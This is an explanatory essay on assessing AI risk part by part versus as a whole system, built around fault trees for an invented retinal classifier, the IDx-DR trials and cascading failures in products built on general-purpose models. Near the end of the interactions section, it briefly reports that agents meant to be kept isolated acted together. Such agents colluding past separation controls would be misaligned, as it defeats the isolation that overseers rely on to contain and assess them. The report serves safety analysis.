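# Assessing general-purpose AI part by part or as a whole system

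## What a risk assessor divides, and what the two approaches assume

A risk assessor works out how a product could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so that somebody can decide what to do about it. For a product that contains artificial intelligence, the decision is usually whether the maker may release it, and on what evidence. Assessors have two broad approaches. In decomposition, the assessor divides a whole into pieces, judges the pieces separately and combines the results. In system-level analysis, the assessor studies how parts, people and organisations affect one another, and looks for harm that can arise even when no part has failed.

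Researchers disagree about which approach suits AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, argue that existing methods look at a dataset, a model or one kind of interaction in isolation, and so miss hazards that come from the connections between them. A stronger version of this criticism is that assessing part by part works tolerably well for a product with one job but fails for a technology that hospitals, banks, schools and courts all use. Testing that claim requires some vocabulary and two invented examples.

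The retinal classifier is a narrow system, meaning that its maker built and tested it for a single stated use. It takes a photograph of the back of a diabetic patient's eye and outputs either "refer to a specialist" or "no referral". Its maker sells it to screening clinics that all use the same type of camera.

The letter assistant drafts discharge letters, which a hospital sends to a patient's family doctor when the patient goes home. A hospital doctor checks and signs each one. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many tasks and that companies build into many products. The hospital pays the outside developer that trained the model for access to it. Banks use the same model to answer complaints, schools use it to mark essays, and courts use it to summarise case files.

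### The basic terms

In engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose one version of the retinal classifier misses treatable disease in one patient in a thousand, while another sends one healthy patient in a thousand to a needless appointment (both figures are invented). The two versions err equally often, but the first is much riskier because patients with missed disease can lose their sight.

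A loss is an outcome that some affected party finds unacceptable. This definition and several below follow Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in the commands and feedback between controllers and what they control. Their examples of losses include death, injury, leaks of sensitive information and damaged reputations. For the letter assistant, a loss would be a patient falling ill on a drug that the hospital had meant to stop. People readily agree that this is a loss, as they do about an aircraft crash. Rismani and colleagues point out that there is no such consensus about many harms from AI. For example, a bank and its customer may well disagree about whether a curt automated refusal is a loss.

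A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst. For example, a letter that has left the hospital with the wrong dose is a hazard, even though the family doctor or a pharmacist may notice the error before it causes harm.

The system boundary separates what the analyst treats as controllable from what the analyst treats as environment. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant, whose engineers cannot control the wind and may not control where the nearest city is, but can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The hospital's managers can change the instructions given to the model and the way a doctor checks the draft. They cannot change how the developer trained the model, so the training lies outside the hospital's boundary and inside the developer's. Neither boundary is the only correct one, because a system,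 as the handbook uses the term, is an abstraction that the analyst chooses, and two competent analysts can choose differently.

A component is a piece of a system that an assessor can specify and test on its own, such as the camera in the eye clinic. An emergent property belongs to the whole system and depends on how the parts interact, so an assessor cannot find it by examining any one part alone. The handbook describes an example from the University of Graz. A flight simulator there had the same rudder pedals as the certified aircraft, but pilots kept breaking the pedals only in the simulator. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel as an aircraft comes to a stop, and without that cue they braked too long and too hard. A bench test of the pedals would not have revealed this. The share of wrong doses in the letter assistant's drafts that the doctor misses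 is also emergent, because it depends on how polished the drafts look, how many letters there are in a shift and how much the doctor has come to trust them.

The distinction between a model and the product that contains it also matters a good deal for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose definition Rismani and colleagues adopt, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input what predictions, content, recommendations or decisions to produce. The model is one component of such a system. The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes models from systems, and large developers now publish "system cards" alongside the older "model cards" because customers often get several models and other software working together. The letter assistant consists of the model, the hospital's instructions to it, the software that pulls data from the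 patient's record, and the screen on which the doctor edits. A test score for the model is evidence about only one of these four parts. The gap between model and product is narrower for the retinal classifier, because its maker tested the model on images from the camera that the clinics use.

### General-purpose technologies

The claim that AI is a special case for risk assessors draws on an idea from economics. In *General Purpose Technologies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1995, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) proposed that a few technologies drive growth across whole eras, and identified them by three features. Such a technology is pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it as an input, and it has a lot of room for technical improvement. It also has what they call innovational complementarities, meaning that progress in the technology makes research and development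 more productive in the sectors that use it.

Electricity shows all three. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower installed in American manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century and over 80% by 1930. Over the same decades, electric power became steadily cheaper and the motors more efficient. The complementarity was with factory design. A steam engine drove its machines through belts and shafts, so owners had to group the machines around the engine by how much power each needed. Small electric motors let them put a machine wherever the work required it, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg hold that redesigning factories brought gains far beyond the energy savings.

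The third mark is the most difficult for a risk assessor. If the most important effects come from what users invent later, the original maker is badly placed to foresee them. *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan, 2012) makes the related point that inventors often cannot know the future uses of their work, because those uses depend on other inventions or on markets that do not exist yet. The paper is about incentives to invent and does not discuss safety, but the same problem affects safety assessment. An assessor of the retinal classifier can start from its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions that the maker names for the product. The developer of the model inside the letter assistant could write such a list too, but it would probably be out of date within months.

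The marks of a general-purpose technology do not separate it sharply from other technologies. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, observe that most technologies have each mark to some degree. They measured the two best candidates, electricity and information technology, and found that electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries, while the price of information technology fell at least a hundred times faster than the price of electricity had.

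*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) applies the three marks of a general-purpose technology to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and finds "suggestive evidence" that it qualifies. The evidence on pervasiveness is uncertain. A US Census Bureau survey found that roughly 17% of firms used AI in March 2026, whereas the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. The paper attributes much of the gap to sampling, because large corporations are heavily represented in McKinsey's survey but barely in the Census Bureau's. Few adoption measures also separate generative AI from other AI. Signs that generative AI leads to further inventions are easier to find, and include chat interfaces, coding assistants and software agents that handle health-care paperwork. *What innovation paths for AI to become a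 GPT?* (Bresnahan, 2024) is more reserved. It describes the early commercial uses of AI as narrow and very profitable, and argues that AI would need further innovations before it became a general-purpose technology across many sectors.

This argument is about economic growth, and an assessor does not need to wait for economists to settle it. A model can be general-purpose, in the sense that many unrelated products run on it, even if AI as a whole is not yet as widely used as electricity. Most of the difficulties with the letter assistant arise because its model is shared in this way.

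### Four things an assessor can divide

"Breaking the problem down" can mean at least four different operations.

An assessor can divide a product into its parts. Leveson and Thomas describe how engineers split an aircraft by function (propulsion, navigation, braking) or by physical piece (fuselage, engines, wings). The retinal classifier splits into a camera, a filter that rejects blurred images, the model, and a screen that displays the result.

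The assessor can also leave the product whole and divide what people do with it, by use or by sector. One team studies the model in hospitals, another in banks, and someone combines their reports. The retinal classifier has only one use, so this division is trivial.

An assessor can also divide an accident into steps. In the handbook's example of a tank explosion, moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank ruptures under its operating pressure, and flying fragments injure someone. The assessor estimates how likely each step is and combines the estimates along the chain. For the letter assistant, the steps might be that the draft gives a wrong dose, a doctor signs it without noticing, a family doctor prescribes from the letter, and the patient takes the drug.

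Finally, an assessor can divide by the level at which effects appear. A wrong letter affects one patient. Across a hospital, junior doctors may lose practice in summarising cases. Other effects can reach the health care sector or a whole society, and writers on the subject call these systemic risks.

Much of the dispute over decomposition comes from confusing these operations. A critic might show that testing software modules one at a time misses dangerous interactions between them, but that finding about parts doesn't settle whether a health regulator and a banking regulator may each assess the same model for their own sector. A defender makes the same mistake by citing the good record of component testing in aviation as a reason to divide a language model by use.

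Each division depends on assumptions. Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which separate results add up to a correct result for the whole. The parts must operate independently, and each must behave the same alone as it does in place. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and the analyst must be able to take the interactions two at a time and combine them. Weight meets these conditions, so an engineer can weigh the pieces of a machine and add up the figures. The letter assistant probably does not, because a doctor who has signed fifty accurate drafts is likely to read the next one less closely, which creates a feedback loop. Leveson and Thomas state the conditions in their handbook for components and for events in a chain, so applying them to sectors and levels needs a separate argument.

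System-level analysis also makes assumptions, which get less attention. It treats safety as a matter of control, in which somebody or something must keep the system's behaviour within limits and receive feedback on whether the control is working. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with air traffic control, which keeps aircraft apart while each airline pursues its own schedule. The hospital has people in a comparable position, but it is harder to say who would fill it for one model used in hospitals, banks, schools and courts. The developer sees only part of what happens. The handbook counts regulation, insurance and the courts as forms of control, but their feedback tends to arrive late.

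### Where the two approaches come from

Component methods grew out of military engineering. In the 1940s the US armed forces developed failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers consider what would happen if each part of a design failed. Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. Ericson (1999) traces it to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs, who developed it around 1961 so that the Air Force could evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile and estimate the probability of an inadvertent launch. Boeing soon adopted the method for the same missile. Both techniques treat an accident as the result of failures and errors that an analyst can trace step by step. Their users did not see them as limited to hardware. Ericson, for example, includes software, people, procedures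 and timing in what a fault tree can cover.

The rival approach draws on system theory, which engineers first applied to the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. Nancy Leveson gave its best-known statement in safety engineering in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She argued that chains of events explain physical breakdowns and fairly simple systems well, but poorly explain accidents in which every component works as specified. One of her cases is the Mars Polar Lander. When it unfolded its legs, their sensors gave off false signals. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. A defender of the older methods could reply that the requirements were themselves a faulty part, and that a thorough reviewer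 would have caught the omission. Leveson's answer is that the fault lay in the design of the system, where an analyst who goes through components one by one is unlikely to look. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she wrote in her later book *Engineering a Safer World*, in a passage quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). Even so, she and Thomas accept that the assumptions behind decomposition were true, or close enough, for the electromechanical systems of the past, and that they still hold for certain properties of software-heavy ones. The retinal classifier is roughly a borderline case, because it is software but has one job, one kind of input and an output that a specialist can check against the patient's eye.

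## Assessing a narrow system part by part

Suppose the clinics using the retinal classifier also employ a human grader, who rechecks every photograph the classifier has marked "no referral". The camera, the blur filter, the model, the screen and the grader each do one job and pass the result on, so the product is well suited to the two component methods, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis.

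### Failure mode and effects analysis

The assessor lists the ways each part can fail. For each failure, the assessor records what it would do to the patient and gives three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, and frequency measures how often the failure happens. Detectability measures how hard it is to notice the failure before it does harm, so a high score is bad here too. The scores in the three rows below are invented, and a real worksheet would have many more rows.

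| Part | Failure | Effect on the patient | Severity | Frequency | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Lets an unusable image through | The disease does not show, and the clinic sends the patient home | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Model | Misses disease in a usable image | The clinic sends the patient home unless the grader notices | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Model | Reports disease in a healthy eye | The patient goes to a needless appointment | 3 | 6 | 8 | 144 |

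The detectability scores depend on who comes next in the chain. The grader catches most of the model's misses, so those misses score a 3. But the grader cannot find disease in a picture that does not show it, and never sees patients the classifier has already referred.

Many teams multiply the three scores into a "risk priority number", shown in the last column, and deal with the highest numbers first. However, the scores only show order. A 9 is worse than a 3, but nobody has established that it is three times as bad, and multiplying makes sense only if it is. In the table, a failure that can blind a patient ties with one that wastes an afternoon. The tie depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the assessor had scored lost sight as 8, still far above a needless appointment, the filter's failure would have dropped to 128 and ranked below the false alarm, though nothing in the clinic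 would have changed. One-point increases also have unequal effects. Raising the filter's frequency score from 2 to 3 adds 72 points, while raising its severity score from 9 to 10 adds only 16.

It is safer to keep the severity and frequency scores separate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses a grid from a US military standard that pairs a severity category with a frequency category, so "2B" means a critical and probable harm. Someone still has to decide whether a 2B matters more than a 1D (catastrophic but remote), but that decision is visible.

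Most of the worksheet's value probably comes from the listing anyway. Listing makes the assessor think about the filter, which a team focused on its model's accuracy could easily forget. The worksheet has no way to combine the rows, since failures are assessed one at a time.

### A fault tree for missed disease

The unwanted event here is the clinic failing to refer a patient who has the disease. The assessor asks what could cause this, writes the answers underneath, and repeats the question for each answer until every branch ends in an event whose probability somebody can estimate. Gates connect the levels. An OR gate means that any one of the lower events is enough to cause the event above it, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen.

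The top gate of this tree is an OR gate because the clinic can miss the patient in two ways. The filter can let an unusable image through, in which case we assume for simplicity that neither the model nor the grader finds anything wrong. Or the image can be good, but the model and the grader both miss the disease. An AND gate joins these last two failures because both must happen.

Now for the invented numbers. Among patients with the disease, an unusable image slips through in 1% of cases. The model misses 5% of those with usable images, and the grader misses 10% of the patients whom the model has missed. For an AND gate the assessor multiplies, which gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, provided that the 10% really comes from images the model got wrong and not from average ones. For an OR gate it is easiest to find the chance that nothing goes wrong and subtract it from 1:

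1 − (0.99 × 0.995) = 1 − 0.98505 = 0.01495

Of 10,000 patients with the disease, the clinic therefore misses about 150.

The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows which part to improve. The filter causes about 100 of the 150 misses, even though it fails only a fifth as often as the model. Halving the filter's error rate would prevent about 50 misses, while halving the model's would prevent about 25. An engineer who looked only at the two error rates would probably have spent the money on the model. The tree also shows that the clinic would miss nearly 600 patients without the grader.

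No AND gate protects against the filter's failure, so that failure alone is enough to lose a patient. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, advise against such designs. They recommend treating AI components as black boxes, checking them from outside, and using enough layers of defence that no single failure can cause an accident. The grader checks the model in this way. The clinics could extend this check to the filter by telling the grader to call back any patient whose photograph looks doubtful.

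### What the calculation depends on

Khlaaf thinks neither technique suits AI. Both suit hardware, whose parts break at random and at rates engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, which means they have a definite cause in the design and recur until someone changes it. Machine learning adds a further problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so an engineer cannot identify its errors by examining the design.

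She is right about where the errors come from, but the retinal calculation can still be valid. A model that no longer changes will misread the same photograph every time, but the patients being photographed vary. The 5% figure therefore depends on both the model and the group of patients, and the maker can measure it by testing the model on a fair sample of that group. The same model would probably have a higher figure at a clinic with older patients and more cataracts.

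This is why knowing the population matters so much. The single intended use also matters, because it determines the event at the top of the tree. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise say that when a system is built for a specific purpose, engineers can identify and quantify the possible harms and work out from them how dependable the system has to be. The interfaces are also specified. The filter receives a photograph of a stated kind from a stated camera, and the model gives one of two answers, so separate teams can test the two parts and still produce figures that fit the same tree.

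People must also agree on what counts as a failure. Experts can disagree about this even in eye screening. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, six ophthalmologists graded the same patients, and their agreement scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers therefore set a rule in advance, such as a majority vote among expert readers, which makes the standard partly a convention. The letter assistant has no equivalent rule for what makes a good letter, and its model has no fixed list of uses.

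### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated vehicles write down the conditions in which a system is meant to work, which they call its operational design domain. A car's domain might be motorways in clear weather, and evidence that the car is safe there does not show that it is safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators similarly certify a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements, and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

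She proposes that assessors of AI define a domain under five headings. Two are the application, such as human health or finance, and the people involved, including those whose data trained the model. A third, which she calls "vector", is the part of the system through which a hazard arises, anywhere from the sensors to the screen. The other two are protected characteristics, such as age and race, and assets, such as data and money. The assessor then looks for hazards that arise from combinations of these headings. In one of her examples, the application is health, the vector is training data and the characteristic is race. A skin cancer classifier trained on too few images of some groups is more likely to miss cancer in patients who are not white. She rates this hazard 2B.

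For the retinal classifier, the domain might be adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of eye disease, photographed by trained staff with one specified camera in a screening clinic. Outside any of those limits, the 1%, 5% and 10% in the fault tree are guesses. Khlaaf proposes the framework but reports no trial of it. She also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, which is the most important number in a fault tree.

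### IDx-DR, a real retinal device

IDx-DR does much the same job as the invented classifier, but no human grader checks its answers. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018, it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that could give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image.

IDx-DR's developers built and tested it in pieces. One algorithm checks the quality of the photographs. Separate detectors look for signs of disease, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. The developers trained and validated each detector separately, along with the algorithm that combines their outputs into a single result. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, records a hazard analysis with causes, severities and controls, and tests of individual software units, the units working together and the complete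 system. A small study of how people, camera and software worked together took 240 sets of images from 24 participants and found 99.6% agreement across operators and cameras.

The trial of the whole device is the main evidence. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten American primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. The maker funded the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from accessing it until the trial ended. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients' eyes, and three expert readers decided by majority who had the disease.

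Both sides produced a usable result for 819 patients. The device found 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87%, against a target of 85%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). It beat the target for finding disease only narrowly. The 95% confidence interval reached down to 81.8%, and the study formally tested only whether the true figure was above 75%. However, the cases it missed were less advanced, and it flagged all 16 patients with the proliferative form, in which abnormal new blood vessels grow.

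A further 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease, got no result because their photographs were too poor even after retakes and eye drops to widen the pupil. Under the device's labelling, staff should retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist, but what happens in practice depends on the clinic. With the same software, a clinic that refers them picks up 183 of 208 patients with disease, or 88%, while a clinic that sends them home picks up 83%, which is below the target.

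An almost identical version of the system had detected 97% of disease in a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues gave several reasons for the drop to 87%: novices took poorer photographs, the reference pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina, and the patients were a less selected group. A fault tree filled in from bench tests can therefore be seriously wrong. An assessor who had entered the laboratory's 3% for missed disease would have used a figure about four times too low, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

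US rules now require evidence about both the parts and the whole system for retinal diagnostic software. The online federal rulebook (eCFR, *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*) says a maker must have measures to manage the failure of any subsystem component. The maker must also test clinical performance under the anticipated conditions of use, measure how results vary with the operator and the camera, and warn users not to screen for other diseases, so part-by-part evidence alone would not be enough, even for a device this narrow. The company behind IDx-DR later paired its software with a cheaper handheld camera and kept essentially the same quality check, but it still ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

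### What happened in clinics

The most consistent finding since then is that many patients get no result. In the trial, 96% of the patients with a reference grading got a result from the system. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) followed 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, and only 63% got a result. Staff could not obtain images from 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of another 26%.

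The two studies are not directly comparable. The German protocol did not allow eye drops, and staff could not retake an image that the software had rejected. Patients were aged 8 to 92, some had already been treated for eye disease, and some were photographed with a second model of camera. Nearly all of this falls outside the conditions of the American trial, so the German result does not show that the trial was wrong. But Hunfeld and colleagues ruled out drops and retakes partly to imitate a busy clinic with no eye doctor present. If clinics really work that way, the trial's conditions were too narrow for how people want to use the device.

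Some of the causes are physical. Only 32% of patients with pupils smaller than 3 mm got a result. Other causes involve the operator. When a medical student began taking the photographs, the software rejected 47% of patients on the first day. By the fourth day it rejected none, but after a break of more than six months it rejected 19%. The student photographed only 86 patients, but the results suggest that an assessor should not assume the operator has a fixed failure rate, whereas a camera might have one.

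Other clinics report the same problem to different degrees. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* found that IDx-DR could assess two thirds of 1,716 patients. A review of retinal AI in use, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the software could not grade 3% to 24% of images. The software is only part of the cause. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* covers a different product at 45 sites, where the algorithm could not grade 21% of photographs for retinopathy and human graders could not grade 13%.

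When IDx-DR does give an answer, it tends to err on the side of caution. In the German hospital, it rated the disease as more severe than an eye doctor's full examination did in 41% of the patients it could grade, and as less severe in 5%, or 26 patients. For 23 of those 26, an ophthalmologist who graded the same photographs also rated the disease too mild, probably because the damage lay outside the picture. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, two specialists agreed with all 795 of the device's negative findings, but they judged the same images as the device, so their agreement doesn't rule out damage outside the picture.

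A cautious system sends some patients to appointments they don't need. In the study with the six ophthalmologists, IDx-DR found 141 of the 142 patients who needed referral, but it also flagged 191 of the 616 who did not.

The fault tree also leaves out patients who are never photographed. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. A randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, suggests that a quick automated examination can bring more of them in. Higher attendance could matter more than a few points of accuracy. For example, if 80% of patients with the disease (an invented figure) took a test that detects 87% of cases, it would find 70% of all cases. A perfect examination would find only 50% if half of them attended.

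## Checking whether results for the parts can be combined

The fault tree for the eye clinic combined three error rates into one figure for missed patients. This calculation is sound only under certain conditions, four of which an assessor can check beforehand. Somebody must be able to specify what each part does. The parts must interact weakly, or in ways the assessor knows. They must fail independently, or somebody must have measured how often they fail together. The property under assessment, such as safety or privacy, must be one that the whole system has if all its parts have it.

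This test is more lenient than Leveson and Thomas's assumptions for decomposition, which rule out feedback and dependence. It allows the parts to influence one another and fail together, as long as the assessor can quantify these effects.

### Specifying the parts

A specification states what a part must do with a given input, so that a tester can tell success from failure. How hard it is to write one depends on how much of the product is AI. Bloomfield and Rushby place systems on a spectrum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything".

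A self-driving car is near the perception end. A neural network may recognise the pedestrians, but conventional engineering handles much of the rest. The network has a specified task, and conventional software or a differently built AI can act as a guard that checks its output while the car drives, much as the grader checks the retinal classifier.

Some products near the far end consist of a general language model, some instructions and perhaps the ability to press buttons on a screen. Bloomfield and Rushby say that correctness is hard to specify and check for these products, because people know a good result only when they see it. Developers train such a model to suppress harmful and useless output, but the training is imperfect because the model has "huge numbers of individually rare defects". A test of ordinary size would probably miss most of them.

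The letter assistant is close to this end, but an assessor can still use component methods for some of it. Conventional software could compare every drug and dose in a draft with the hospital's prescribing record and hold any letter that does not match. That guard has a clear specification, so component methods can handle wrong doses. Nobody could write a similar rule for whether a letter gives the family doctor the right impression of how ill the patient was. A second language model could judge that, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect much checking to need more AI. The assessor would then have to find out whether the two models make the same mistakes.

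It would help if an assessor could divide the model itself. Interpretability researchers look for working parts inside trained networks. By 2026 they could identify many internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and could trace how some of them combine to produce an answer. In 2025, researchers at the developer Anthropic asked one of its models for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the features help produce the answer. However, the researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

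These features cannot yet serve as components in a safety analysis. A researcher names a feature after seeing which examples activate it, so there is no specification to check it against. The tracing explains one answer at a time and doesn't show how often the model fails across the thousands of letters a hospital sends. Without a complete list of features, the assessor also can't tell how much of the model's behaviour the named ones account for.

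Engineers of conventional systems can also leave important information out of an interface document. Leveson and Thomas describe an example from two engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration. An aircraft's flap controller sends other systems a signal meaning "flaps extended". The interface document specifies the signal's format and timing, but not how the controller determines its value. The signal could mean that the flaps have left the "up" position, which is true almost as soon as they move, or that they have reached the first extended position, which can take 5 to 10 seconds. It could also report the position of the pilot's lever, which does not indicate where the flaps are if the hydraulics have failed. If the controller's designers change the signal's meaning, the document stays the same, and the engineers whose systems use the signal may never learn of the change.

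The hospital is in the same position whenever the developer updates the model. The model still takes in text and returns text, so the interface has not changed, but the hospital's test results describe the old version.

### Weak or known interactions

The parts of almost any system affect one another a little, so an assessor needs to know how much interaction is safe to ignore. The economist Herbert Simon's 1962 idea of near-decomposability is one way to think about this. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in hours, while those across the whole building take days. For the first few hours, the rooms therefore have almost no effect on one another. Later they do affect one another, but only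 through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

Results from assessing the parts separately hold only for a limited time. For example, a one-day trial of the letter assistant would end before the doctor trusted the drafts enough to read them much less closely.

Simon argued that near-decomposable systems are common in nature, although they are a tiny share of all imaginable systems. His building example is convenient because a small heat leak has only a small effect. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that the 1962 version did not consider non-linearity, where an effect can be disproportionate to its cause, and that this is a problem for near-decomposability.

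Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which a small cause led one Navy aircraft to fire a live missile at another. The aircraft were transporting missiles, and one pilot had orders to carry out a test on the way. As planned, he aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the aircraft's software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

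The pilot followed the plan and the software did what its designers intended. An assessor could have examined the test plan, the missiles and the selection software separately and approved all of them. But the interaction between them was neither weak nor known, since the position of an antenna determined whether a harmless shot became a live one.

In products that run on a general-purpose model, components from different companies also interact. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" for the way effects build up as components pass their results along. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells his company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed, and a database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies this as a crisis, another model writes a response, and the company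 ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress.

Two common ways of auditing AI could overlook this. Auditors of a model mostly run standard tests on it alone, or vary one component, such as the developer's instructions, while holding the others fixed. Auditors of a finished product examine its output. They might notice the needless report, but Neumann and Singh argue that they often could not trace it to a cause, and that they may miss behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Auditing is also harder because each company usually sees only the components it manages. Publishing a model's internal parameters helps only partly, because the software around the model can remain hidden.

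The letter assistant could produce a cascade too. Suppose the record software sends the model a list of the patient's current drugs, and the hospital's instructions tell the model to keep letters short and mention current treatment only. The letter then omits any drug that the ward stopped. The family doctor's records still list that drug, so the doctor keeps prescribing it. The record software, the model and the family doctor have all done what they should. The instructions would do no harm if the family doctor's list updated automatically, so they are not solely to blame.

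Neumann and Singh support their case with a survey of existing audits and an imagined example, which show that current audits can miss a cascade but not how often they do. They expect the problem to grow with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by choosing and using other software. An agent can assemble its chain of components while it runs, so the assessor has no fixed chain to examine. When several agents work together, the choices of one can change what the others do next. Keeping agents apart would satisfy the condition on interactions, but only if the separation works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had acted together.

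### Dependent failures

In the original fault tree, the grader missed 10% of the patients whom the model had missed. Suppose someone now tests the grader on exactly those images and finds that the true figure is 40% (all the retinal numbers here are invented). The AND gate then gives 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, and the whole tree gives:

1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 1 − 0.9702 = 0.0298

The clinic therefore misses about 298 of every 10,000 patients with the disease, double the earlier figure. This also changes where the clinic should spend its money.

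| | Grader misses 10% of the model's misses | Grader misses 40% of the model's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patients missed per 10,000 with the disease | 150 | 298 |
| Patients saved by halving the filter's error rate | 50 | 49 |
| Patients saved by halving the model's error rate | 25 | 99 |

The filter was the better investment under the old figure, but the model is better by a factor of two under the new one, even though neither has changed.

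An assessor could easily get this wrong, because the grader may still miss only 10% of images overall. The 40% applies only to the images the model missed. If those images are hard for both software and people, the grader is least reliable where the clinic needs a second check. The link between the model's misses and the grader's can also look weak. With these figures, the correlation is only about 0.23, where 0 means no link, yet the two fail together four times as often as they would by chance.

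Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which the same malfunction created a hazard and disabled the safeguard against it. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system that cleared smoke by opening and closing valves, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the smoke could not be directed properly out of the aircraft. Multiplying the chance of a battery fault by the ordinary chance of a smoke-control fault would have greatly underestimated the risk of both happening together.

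Defenders of component methods have a good reply to such cases. Once an engineer knows about the shared power supply, a fault tree can show it as one event that feeds both branches. The same approach works for the eye clinic. Suppose the hard images are hazy because the patients have cataracts. Among 10,000 usable images of diseased eyes, 1,000 are hazy. The model misses 350 of the hazy images and 150 of the 9,000 clear ones, which is its usual 5%. The grader misses 55% of hazy images and 5% of clear ones, which comes to 10% overall. If haze is the only thing that links their errors, the assessor can multiply within each group:

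(350 × 0.55) + (150 × 0.05) = 192.5 + 7.5 = 200

Together they miss 200 patients, or 40% of the model's 500 misses. Multiplying the two overall rates would have given only 50. The same method gives the right answer once the assessor adds a branch for haze.

Suppliers can also pass on such knowledge. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that a manufacturer build its assurance case from those of its suppliers. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe. Each supplier's case would link to the models behind its argument, including the component's design, hazard assessment and fault tree. A camera maker that knew its pictures were worse for patients with cataracts could record that where the clinic's assessor would see it.

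This reply works only if somebody has discovered the dependence, and measuring it takes a lot of data. In a study of 1,000 patients with disease and usable images, the model would miss about 50. If the grader missed 20 of those 50, the grader's estimated miss rate for such patients would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 54%. Even if every other figure in the tree were exact, the clinic could then miss from about 230 to 365 patients per 10,000. In the main trial of IDx-DR, the device missed disease in only 25 people, so even a trial of that size would provide little evidence about how often a human checker fails on the same patients.

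For the letter assistant, the likely shared cause is harder to measure than haze. A language model tends to write plausible errors, which are the kind a tired doctor misses. An assessor could plant errors in drafts and count how many the doctors catch, but the result would depend on whether the planted errors resembled the model's own. Other products that run on the same model share its faults, so failures in a bank and a hospital may not be independent either.

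### Properties that carry over

An assessor can know the parts and their interactions well and still find that, for the property of interest, results for the parts can't be combined into a result for the whole system. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) gives the accuracy of a sensor as an example of a property that makes sense for a single part but, like Leveson, treats safety as largely a property of the whole system. Researchers have worked out in detail how two other properties, privacy and fairness, behave when parts are combined, and the results for the two are very different.

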